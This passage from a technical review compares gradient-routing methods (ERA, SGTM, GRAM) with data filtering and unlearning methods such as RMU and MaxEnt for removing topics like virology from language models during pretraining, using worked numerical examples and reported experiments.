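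They added randomly initialised neurons to certain layers, called target layers, then trained the expanded model from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forget stories, they reduced the learning rate for the original neurons in the target layers, sometimes below zero, so that the added neurons did most of the learning. Training on retain stories updated both the original and added neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

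Repairing the model after the deletion can be essential. In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on educational web text and routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.93 to 4.86, a larger increase than the 1.69 on the biology papers that the model was supposed to forget. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, and some retraining on two biology examples to test the removal, the loss on web text fell back to 2.96.

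The damage probably occurs because ERA's training on retain text also updates the forget neurons. These neurons then learn some general functions that the rest of the model comes to depend on.

### Masking activations or parameters

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, while Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of parameters. The two methods give different updates in a small example.

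In a simplified example, the residual stream is a single number and an MLP block has one retain unit. The block receives the number 1. The unit multiplies it by an input weight of 2 to get an activation of 2, then multiplies that by an output weight of −1 to get −2, which the block adds to the stream. The text comes from the forget set, and the output error, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the block's output, is 0.5.

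The slope for the output weight is the activation times the output error, 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Masking the activation gradient doesn't affect this product, because it blocks only the gradient that passes further back through the unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, one forget example moves the output weight from −1.0 to −1.1, even though the weight belongs to a retain unit. Masking the parameter gradients sets the output weight's slope to zero.

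| Slope of the loss with respect to | Ordinary training | Activation gradient masked | Parameter gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain unit's output weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Retain unit's input weight | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Number entering the block | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The bottom row matters for the forget parameters in earlier blocks, which learn from the slope of the loss with respect to the number entering this block. That number affects the loss along two paths. The residual stream carries it past the block and contributes 0.5 to the slope, while the retain unit contributes 0.5 × (−1) × 2 = −1.0. Masking the activation gradient removes the retain unit's contribution, so the slope changes from −0.5 to 0.5 and the earlier forget parameters move in the wrong direction. I chose the numbers to make the sign flip. It often won't flip in practice, but the mask still blocks the signal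 through nearly all of a real block's units.

ERA also lets the forget set update layers outside the target layers as usual, which gives forget text another way to affect the parameters that remain. Shilov and colleagues compared masking activation gradients with masking parameter gradients in a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. When they masked activation gradients, the final losses on biology and on other topics were roughly what a model trained without the biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its training. When they masked parameter gradients, the loss on other topics was far closer to that of ordinary training.

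Setting a parameter's gradient to zero doesn't always stop the parameter from changing. AdamW, the optimiser in both the SGTM and GRAM experiments, moves each parameter along a running average of its recent gradients and shrinks it slightly at every step. Developers can prevent this by giving each group of parameters its own optimiser and skipping the step for any group that should stay fixed.

### Selective Gradient Masking

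SGTM divides the training data into three classes and treats each differently.

| Training text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as retain | All except the forget parameters | Retain parameters only |

The unlabelled class is for text that the developer can't classify with confidence, which can be most of the data. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues put a random 10% of the non-biology text in the retain class and left the rest unlabelled. In the bilingual experiment, they put 25% of the English text in the retain class.

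Every transformer block has its own forget neurons and heads. A forget neuron includes its input weights and its output vector. A forget head includes the matrices that compute its result and the rows of the output matrix that write it to the residual stream. All other parameters are retain parameters, including the embeddings unless the developer decides otherwise. Unlike ERA, SGTM has no repair step after ablation.

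### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

GRAM lets a developer remove some topics and keep others. Each MLP layer has a large core and one small module per topic, and its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if not. The core is always on. Roland and colleagues called the method GR-MoE, for gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, in their conference abstract, but it has no learned router. The label on the training text determines which modules are on.

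When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module updates on every virology batch, but the shared weights, which include the core, attention layers and embeddings, update on only a fraction of them. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights always update. On a fraction of these batches, the developer also switches on a randomly chosen module, which updates too. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, Roland and colleagues updated the shared weights on half of the batches from those four subjects and switched on a random module for 20% of the general batches.

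Letting virology text update the shared weights improves the rest of the model, though it may seem to defeat the purpose. Roland and colleagues trained on short children's stories, with four story topics in modules, and varied how much the text on those topics could update the shared weights. The table gives compute ratios, the share of an ordinary training run's compute that would reach the same loss.

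| Topic batches that update the shared weights | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module deleted | Topic, deleted then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With no updates to the shared weights, the model still reached 0.69 on the deleted topics, so the fraction controls only how much remains above that level. Roland and colleagues recommend a fraction of 0.3 to 0.5 as a compromise. A developer who plans to delete a module permanently and will never need its topic has reason to use a lower fraction.

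Adding more topics caused few problems. Roland and colleagues increased the number of story topics with modules from 4 to 20, keeping the topics' combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio for general stories stayed at about 0.88, and the ratios for topics with their modules on stayed near 0.9. Removal became slightly less thorough because each module had less text to learn from.

Gradient accumulation, a common way to save memory, can undermine GRAM. Developers split a large batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients and then take one step. If some micro-batches contain virology and others general text, the virology module can receive gradients from both, which can't be separated once added. Virology is such a small share of the data that the gradients from general text easily outweigh its own. Roland and colleagues fixed this by freezing the appropriate modules separately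 for each micro-batch. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio for topics with the module on from 0.75 to 1.11 and for general text from 0.94 to 0.99, with almost no effect on removal. They had previously compensated by showing the model each topic three or four times as often, which they now think is unnecessary.

### Training the model with the module absent

Routing the forget set to certain neurons doesn't guarantee that the model will work without them. Suppose a correct prediction on English text needs a score of 1.0, and the retain neurons supply 0.7 while the Spanish neurons supply 0.3. The loss is already low, so training leaves both as they are. When the developer deletes the Spanish neurons, the score drops to 0.7 and the model gets worse at English.

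Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) observed this dependence in *Memorization Sinks*. They routed repeated texts to one group of MLP neurons and all other text to the rest, using masks like those of Cloud and colleagues. Even before any deletion, the model performed worse on new text than an ordinary model. Deletion caused further damage, which grew as training went on. They also proved that, in a two-layer linear network, neurons trained on separate data can come to depend on each other.

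SGTM avoids much of this by switching off the forget parameters on retain text, so the retain neurons have to supply the full 1.0 on their own. GRAM does the same whenever it trains on general text without a module. Roland and colleagues' test of the fraction of general batches with a random module on shows how much this matters:

| General batches with a random module on | General stories, all modules deleted | General stories, one module on |
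|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 40% to 80% | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| All | 0.79 | Not reported here |

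## What routing does when much of the data is unlabelled

Routing needs labels, and a developer who has labels could instead filter the labelled text out of the training data. If the labels are accurate, filtering is usually the better choice, because it is simpler and is the standard for complete removal. The argument for routing is that real labels don't cover all the text a developer wants to target.

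Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through. Unwanted passages also appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Any document the classifier misses stays in the filtered data and trains the whole model as usual.

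The same is true of routing, since unlabelled text updates all the parameters. It therefore isn't obvious why routing should do any better. Cloud and colleagues propose that the forget parameters also take up much of what the model learns from unlabelled forget examples. They call this absorption.

### How absorption could work

Cloud and colleagues describe it in three steps. Routing the labelled data to one region of the network creates features there that are useful beyond the labelled examples. Those features then reduce the model's prediction errors on related text that nobody routed. With less error left to correct, training doesn't build the same features elsewhere. In the bilingual model, for example, neurons trained on labelled Spanish stories would also respond to unlabelled ones, leaving less Spanish for the other neurons to learn.

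Suppose the model's prediction is *r* + *f*, where *r* comes from the retain parameters and *f* from the forget parameters. The correct prediction for Spanish text is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The slopes of the loss for *r* and *f* are then both equal in size to the error, 1 − *r* − *f*. If *r* and *f* start at zero, the first unlabelled Spanish example pushes *r* with a strength of 1. If routing has already raised *f* to 0.9, the error is 0.1 and the example pushes *r* only a tenth as hard. If training continues until the error is gone, *r* and *f* share the remaining 0.1 equally, so deleting the forget parameters leaves a prediction of 0.05. A filtered model has no *f*, so the same unlabelled examples would eventually raise its *r* to 1.

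In that example the two parts receive equal gradients, and routing helps only by making the update smaller. It can also change how the model divides an update between the two parts. Suppose each part has one neuron that responds to Spanish, with a strength of 0.9 in the forget part and 0.1 in the retain part. The prediction is

$$0.1\,w_r + 0.9\,w_f$$

where *w*ᵣ and *w*_f are the neurons' output weights. The slope for each weight is the error times the neuron's strength, so the forget weight receives nine times the gradient, however large the error is. The same strengths then multiply the changes in the weights. After one update, the forget part therefore accounts for 81 times as much of the change in the prediction as the retain part does, and deletion removes about 99% of what the model learned from the example.

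Ward and colleagues call the smaller update inoculation, and use "absorption" only for the smaller share of each update that goes to the retain parameters. Cloud and colleagues mostly describe the smaller update in their three steps, but add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. Here "absorption" covers both effects, but the difference matters for knowledge. If an unlabelled document contains a fact that appears in no labelled one, the forget parameters can't already predict it, so the error and the update are both large. Only an uneven split can then keep the fact out of the retain parameters.

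Both effects require the forget parameters to be switched on while the model trains on unlabelled text. SGTM switches them off for text in its retain class, so a Spanish story that ends up there by mistake trains the retain parameters in full. A developer should therefore put only text that is almost certainly clean in the retain class and leave everything doubtful unlabelled. The bilingual experiments didn't test the effect of such mistakes, because their retain class contained only genuine English.

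### Hiding labels from ERA

Cloud and colleagues tested ERA with missing labels on stories about forests and trees. They labelled only some of these stories and treated the unlabelled ones as retain stories, which update both the original and the added neurons. Whenever labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than data filtering did. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports increases of about 0.5 for ERA and 0.3 for filtering when half of the forget stories were labelled, and about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter were.

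Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forget stories to check for suppression. ERA still had the higher forget loss, although retraining on so few stories is a mild test.

They ran the same test on DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of data its own MLP in every layer. One MLP processed only the labelled forest stories and the other processed everything else. When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forget MLPs and using the others made the model better at forest stories, because the other MLPs had trained on the unlabelled forest stories as well as the much larger retain set. The forget MLPs were off for unlabelled text, so they could not reduce the errors on it or receive any of the updates from it. Giving the forget set its own parameters is therefore not enough for absorption.

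### Leakage in the bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues moved a growing share of the Spanish stories from the forget class to the unlabelled class. A filter that missed even a few of these stories lost much of its effect, while SGTM's forget loss fell more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, SGTM's final forget loss was almost the same as a perfect filter's.

To measure how much of the unlabelled Spanish ended up outside the forget parameters, they trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens in training to the forget loss. They could then look up the forget loss of an SGTM model on the curve and define

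$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same forget loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of these two counts, was therefore about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

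These figures come from uncalibrated losses, although Shilov and colleagues calibrated the others they report for the bilingual model. An uncalibrated forget loss can exaggerate how much Spanish is gone, so true leakage may be higher. But the measure can also overstate leakage, because labelled Spanish also updates the embeddings, which remain after deletion, and the formula attributes anything the model learned that way to the unlabelled text.

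Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A larger share of forget parameters can't explain the improvement, because every model had one forget attention head and 64 forget neurons per block. Those neurons made up an eighth of each MLP layer in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. But the largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, on a correspondingly larger dataset, so it saw far more labelled Spanish. The drop in leakage could therefore come from model size, the extra labelled text, or both.

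Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The number of planted examples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. But poisoned examples are designed to have a large effect, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from text that a classifier misses. The harm also depends on how much text is missed. A leakage of 0.7% on 10 billion missed tokens would be equivalent to 70 million tokens of ordinary training on the subject.

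Classifiers also flag harmless text by mistake. Filtering discards that text, while SGTM stores what the model learns from it in parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual experiment. When the classifier missed some of the Spanish, SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering for most combinations of errors, and this advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM also had a higher retain loss for most combinations, but this disadvantage shrank as the classifier became less accurate.

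### Do the gradients go where the explanation predicts?

Higher forget losses show that routing tolerates missing labels, but they don't show why. Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by measuring how strongly individual texts would update each part of the bilingual model. For each text they computed the relative gradient norm,

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta} L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

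which is the overall size of the gradient for a group of parameters divided by the overall size of the parameters themselves. They treated every text as unlabelled and masked nothing.

Spanish produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English did the opposite. The forget parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. The second numerical example predicts this uneven split, and Shilov and colleagues regard it as evidence for absorption.

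The retain parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, with English only slightly ahead. If size alone determined what these parameters learned, they should have learned a good deal from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, but they didn't measure direction. They also took their measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show how unlabelled Spanish would update a model whose Spanish was already well localised. The measurements don't cover early training, when the forget parameters hold no more knowledge of Spanish than the rest of the model.

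Ward and colleagues report that the gradient norms of the two sets of parameters did not separate strongly in their exploratory runs in toy environments. They give no figures, and they used reinforcement learning to train adapters on a frozen model, which is quite different from pretraining on two languages. Their result suggests that a clear separation in gradient norms may not be a general feature of routing, but it doesn't refute Shilov and colleagues' finding. Ward and colleagues describe their own evidence for absorption as weak and the earlier evidence as suggestive.

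### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on more realistic data, using a 400-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They randomly removed the labels from half of the training data. When they trained GRAM on the unlabelled half, they switched on and updated the core and all four modules. They compared GRAM with filtering and with low-rank adapters trained on top of a filtered model, both of which treated unlabelled text as general text.

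| Method | Labels | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Half | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | Half | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapters | Half | Not listed here | 0.85 |

The figures are compute ratios, so the filtered model predicted the four subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. GRAM lowered this to 60%, a difference far larger than the variation between the three runs of each method. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, while a filter with every label available scored only 0.92. Roland and colleagues attribute the filter's shortfall to the missing specialist text, which would also have taught the model about other subjects.

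For this test, Roland and colleagues reduced each GRAM module from 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP layer to 1.25%, and cut the core to 95%, because they found such changes necessary for good performance. Settings chosen with complete labels may therefore not work when many labels are missing.

Roland and colleagues say in their blog post about GRAM that modules unrelated to an unlabelled text learn far less from it than the relevant module does, but the published comparison doesn't establish this because all four modules were deleted together. The result would have been the same if virology from unlabelled papers had ended up in the cybersecurity module. That makes no difference to a developer who wants to remove everything, but one who wants to delete virology and keep cybersecurity would need a separate test. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as the likely explanation for GRAM's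 advantage and acknowledge that they haven't tested it directly.

### When the classifier misses a particular kind of text

In these tests of ERA, SGTM and GRAM, the researchers removed labels at random. The unlabelled Spanish stories had the same vocabulary and plots as the labelled ones, so neurons trained on one group were bound to respond to the other. Real classifiers make more systematic errors. One trained on virology papers might reliably recognise papers but miss laboratory notes, forum posts and translations.

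In the second numerical example, nearly all the learning goes to the forget part if the forget neuron responds strongly to the missed text, and to the rest of the model if it responds weakly.

| Strength of forget neuron | Strength of retain neuron | Share of the learning that survives deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 99% |

A developer should expect less absorption the more the missed text differs from the labelled text. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question, and Ward and colleagues name random labelling as a limitation of their fine-tuning experiment. Their reinforcement-learning experiments use monitors with systematic blind spots, but these experiments concern behaviour that arises after pretraining.

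A few pretraining experiments come closer to the real problem. In one, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This is only weak evidence of absorption, because language models tend to represent related words in similar ways anyway.

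The virology experiment is more informative. Its 20 routed tokens included "RNA", "virus" and "vaccine". After deletion, repair and retraining on two examples, the loss on the biology papers was 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 for ordinary web text. Excluding the routed tokens lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the removal extended well beyond the words that Cloud and colleagues had chosen. But the removal wasn't deep, since an increase of 0.182 means that the correct token was, on average, about 17% less likely than before.

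Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is the best test so far because it used labels from a real classifier. Wikipedia's own topic classifier scores each article on a range of topics, and they labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. An article about a disease might be labelled as medicine and still contain a good deal of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative figure means it would need more.

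| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while preserving more of the neighbouring subjects. The weak filter and SGTM had the same biology labels and trained on the same medical articles, but SGTM retained less biology, as absorption would predict. This happened even though any biology in SGTM's retain class trained only the retain parameters. Removing articles on the military and warfare instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

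The same table suggests that absorption can also remove untargeted knowledge. SGTM lost much more medicine, chemistry and environmental knowledge than the weak filter did, although nobody had labelled articles on those subjects for removal. Forget neurons that respond to biology probably respond to medicine too, and whatever they learn from medical articles is lost when those neurons are removed. Ward and colleagues warn that a forget adapter can similarly learn skills that the developer wanted to keep.

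The text that the classifier missed in this experiment was also fairly easy to absorb. Biology in a medical article uses much the same words as biology in a biology article, so the forget neurons had a good chance of responding to it. Nobody has yet shown that absorption works in pretraining for text that the classifier misses because it looks different.

### Is it worth the loss of general performance?

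*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a sufficiently capable model will learn dangerous material from mislabelled text whenever the material helps it predict that text. A model trained on filtered data can store the material only in its general parameters, whereas a routed model already has designated parameters for it. According to the essay, training therefore doesn't push the routed model to duplicate the material elsewhere. The essay's only caveat is that there must be enough designated parameters to hold it.

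That overstates the case, because the retain part still ends at 0.05 in the first numerical example, where the remaining error pushes both parts equally. SGTM and GRAM also train on labelled general text with the forget parameters switched off. If knowing the dangerous material helps to predict that text, this training will tend to store it in the retain parameters.

Jack Sanderson, commenting on the essay, objects that the leading AI companies will probably choose a method by its general performance, and that routing does worse on this measure. The experiments support him on routing's performance. ERA's retain loss rose in proportion to the amount of text that Cloud and colleagues routed. In the bilingual experiment with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final retain loss matched the filtered model's 80% of the way through training. On Wikipedia, SGTM was 5% behind an ordinary model in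 effective compute (Shilov and colleagues also give 6%) and about 14% behind the model trained with the weak filter. The weak-filter model did better than the ordinary model on general topics because it spent the same number of training steps on less biology.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what the developer would otherwise have to filter. A developer that can find almost all the unwanted text, and can do without the harmless text flagged with it, has little reason to route. If it can find only half, the GRAM experiment suggests routing removes far more than filtering, with a small loss of general performance. The Wikipedia results fall between these cases. Widening the filter beyond biology removed hardly any more biology knowledge and erased most of the model's progress in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where SGTM's losses were smaller. Sanderson thinks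 the main benefit of routing is that it remains feasible in many situations where good filtering is not.

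## Erasure, routing and data filtering compared

If a developer has labelled the whole forget set correctly, a filtered model never trains on any of it, so routing can at best match filtering. Erasure starts from a model that has trained on all of it. Three groups have compared the approaches: Cloud and colleagues tested ERA against filtering and RMU, Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM against the same two methods, and Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against filtering, MaxEnt and low-rank adapters.

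### ERA, RMU and filtering on children's stories

Cloud and colleagues also ran their forest-story test with every label in place, training at least five models per setting on 400,000 stories. They trained the RMU models on all the stories, then applied 500 steps of erasure to the first six blocks. The ERA models had 64 extra neurons in each of the first five blocks. The relearning test again used 64 forest stories, and they recorded the lowest loss each model reached on other forest stories.

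RMU had the highest forget loss immediately after removal, but retraining undid most of its effect. Filtering was the most durable. ERA still had a higher forget loss than RMU after retraining, but the ERA models were worse at everything, including forest stories, even before the researchers deleted the extra neurons. When they measured how much each method had raised the loss from its own starting point, ERA only tied with RMU.

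The damage shows in samples from models that Cloud and colleagues trained on 1.6 million stories. In a story about a kind girl named Lily, the ERA model wrote that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty", while the filtered model's stories about her were fluent. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model made the oak a character called Bob who goes to the store to buy thread, so it had apparently learned to write without learning what an oak tree was. One of the ERA model's garbled continuations put squirrels on a branch, so it may have kept some of the associations and lost some of the grammar. With two samples per model for each prompt, these examples only illustrate the damage and don't measure it.

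Deleting the extra neurons barely changed a control model that had the same expansion and repair but no routing, so deletion alone doesn't explain ERA's effect. Applying RMU to an ERA model made the removal more durable than either method did alone, so a developer can combine routing and erasure.

### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues had no filtered or erased version of their 0.7-billion-parameter virology model, so the model can only be used to compare virology, the subject they routed, with ordinary web text.

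| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, without the routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The model recovered less on biology than on web text, but it also had less biology to train on. The repair used about 4.2 million tokens of web text, whereas the retraining ran for 20 steps on two biology samples. Cloud and colleagues accepted this criticism when a commenter raised it on their announcement of the method. They repeated the test 12 times, retraining on the original training mixture, which contained some of the biology papers. The loss on web text again returned almost to its old level, while the loss on the biology papers stayed about 0.1 above its old level, a little over half the gap in the first test.

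### SGTM, RMU and two filters on Wikipedia

On the bilingual stories, Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM did less damage than ERA, Cloud and colleagues' version of routing. SGTM had a lower retain loss and a higher forget loss, whatever share of the Spanish was left unlabelled.

They compared erasure with SGTM and the weak and strict filters, using the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. For erasure, they applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of the ordinary model. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens. The last column compares the biology text used in fine-tuning with the dataset's roughly 137 million biology tokens.

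| Method | Steps to reach the ordinary model's biology loss | Biology tokens | Share of the dataset's biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The RMU model needed about a tenth of the biology in the dataset to recover what it had lost, which is strong evidence of suppression. The other three needed around two-thirds, so they had to relearn most of the subject.

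SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less certain, because SGTM was also worse on general topics. Shilov and colleagues used an undertrained weak-filter checkpoint as a control, and SGTM's relearning curve converged with that checkpoint's curve in the later stages. The extra 25 steps therefore probably reflect general weakness, and SGTM resists relearning about as well as a weak filter does. Relearning still took more than six times as much biology text with SGTM as with RMU.

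These models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions, so the evidence consists of losses. Biology also accounted for nearly 4% of the training text, probably a larger share than dangerous material makes up in real datasets. Shilov and colleagues regard the results as a proof of concept.

### GRAM, filtering, adapters and MaxEnt

Roland and colleagues first compared GRAM with filtering on two million short stories covering 48 topics. They trained one filtered model on 44 of the topics and four others on those 44 plus one of the remaining topics each. They also trained a single 26-million-parameter GRAM model on all 48, with a module for each of the four remaining topics. It performed almost the same as each filtered model when they switched off the modules for the topics the filtered model had not been trained on.

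They then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four specialist subjects used in their other GRAM experiments. They averaged the results over five configurations, each keeping a different set of subjects. Besides filtering, they tested MaxEnt on a finished model and low-rank adapters (LoRA) on a filtered one.

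Every method kept performance on general text close to a baseline trained on everything. Deleting GRAM's modules or the LoRA adapters removed a subject nearly as well as never training on it. GRAM and LoRA did better than filtering on subjects meant to be kept, possibly because both give each subject its own parameters, whereas a filtered model has to fit its 40 million tokens of virology into the same weights as 16 billion tokens of other text.

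When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects, the filtering, LoRA and GRAM models resisted relearning well, but the MaxEnt model returned nearly to the baseline's performance. The fine-tuning used about half a million tokens, little more than 1% of the baseline's training data on each subject. The MaxEnt model can't have learned a whole subject from so little, so it must have kept most of its knowledge.

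### Why LoRA nearly ties with GRAM

LoRA, though a simple method, succeeded at removal because of how Roland and colleagues used it. They had already filtered all four subjects out of the base model's training data, and training the adapters left the base model's weights unchanged. Deleting every adapter therefore gives back exactly the filtered model. With accurate labels, this is data filtering plus a way to put a subject back, so it removes a subject at least as thoroughly as the filter did. ELM's adapters, by contrast, sit on an unfiltered model, so deleting them would restore the erased knowledge.

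GRAM achieves a similar result in a riskier way, because text on the four subjects also updates its shared weights. Staying close to filtering despite that risk is an achievement, but a developer who has complete, accurate labels and only wants removal has little reason to prefer GRAM. Its advantage when labels are missing, described in the previous section, is a better reason to use it.

Another possible reason is that GRAM's modules combine well. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, which they had never done during training, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone. Adding all four adapters to the LoRA model made it worse in every category. The difference may arise because GRAM's training switches on a random module for some general text, which trains each module not to disrupt predictions outside its subject. An adapter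 trained only on virology gets no such training, so its changes can interfere with those of the other three. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

If the modules combine freely, one training run with four modules gives 16 configurations, while filtering would need a separate run for each. A company could, for example, include the virology module for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. Roland and colleagues say that GRAM's advantages in combining subjects and handling missing labels need further study. They also haven't worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any chat model must do.

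### Removal in larger models

To test whether these results hold for larger models, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size and kept the text on the four subjects at 1% of the general text. At each size they also trained a LoRA model and a model on filtered data that kept only virology out of the four subjects. GRAM's and LoRA's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and each method provided five configurations with a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

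All three methods also removed virology more effectively in larger models, judging by the compute ratio. Removal left larger models further behind a baseline of the same size, and fine-tuning on virology closed less of the gap. In absolute terms, though, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones after the removal.

To see how both can be true, suppose each baseline's loss on virology falls in proportion to the training step raised to the power −0.1, as in the earlier example.

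| Model | Baseline's final virology loss | Compute ratio after removal | Virology loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.00 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| Large | 2.40 | 0.2 | 2.82 |

The removal undid a much larger share of the large model's training on the subject, but the large model still predicts virology better than the small model did with nothing removed. A developer can use the ratio to measure how much a safeguard removes, but needs the absolute level to judge whether a model is safe to release, because a falling ratio does not guarantee a safe level.

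O'Brien and colleagues extended the evidence on filtering to models with 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test of routing at that size, so the evidence for routing in large models is how closely GRAM's results matched those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

### Whether RMU is a fair stand-in for erasure

The evidence against erasure in these experiments comes from RMU and MaxEnt, and other methods might do better. A commenter on Cloud and colleagues' announcement argued that scrambling a model's representations, as RMU does, seems easier to reverse than maximising its loss. The commenter wanted ERA tested against gradient ascent with retain training, and against a successor to SSD followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. A team member replied that RMU represented a class of methods that don't aim at robust removal, but agreed that more comparisons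 would be useful.

Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment partly supports the complaint, because RMU did worse in it than the other two methods. But all three failed on facts from pretraining, the kind of knowledge that routing and filtering are meant to control. MaxEnt, which works on predictions instead of representations, also failed in Roland and colleagues' test.

RMU is a poor stand-in for the best newer erasure methods. In Xiao and colleagues' retraining tests, MLP breaking with CIR and MCU resisted recovery far better. Those tests don't show how well the newer methods would hold up after retraining on tens of millions of tokens of biology, which is how Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM and the filtered models. Until someone runs that test, SGTM's wide margin over RMU in the Wikipedia result doesn't show that it beats erasure in general.

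There is also an argument that no erasure method will catch up. The smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it relearning the task. In the same discussion, the member of Cloud and colleagues' team suspected that pretraining embeds some capabilities so deeply that they can't later be removed robustly without harming general performance, but he said the evidence was still insufficient. The team tried and failed to turn ERA into a fine-tuning method for finished models. That fits his view but is weak evidence about methods designed for finished models.

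### Facts in the prompt and knowledge from related fields

Filtering has limits, and a method that imitates filtering will share them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt.

A model can also work out some of what a filter removed from its training data. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A narrow filter may therefore leave a model able to learn the dangerous part from harmless sources, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. They hope that routing can remove capabilities more precisely, but they concede that removing one may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

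In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a withheld skill a model picks up from the rest of its training data. In their main experiments, they trained models on records of chess games and withheld the skill of responding to check, when a player's king is under attack and the next move must end the threat. The replies to check stayed in the text, but the loss excluded the models' predictions of them, so the models were never trained to make those moves.

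A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king hadn't been in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But when there were several legal replies, the legal move it gave the highest probability was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned from the rest of the game which moves were good, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to answer the check.

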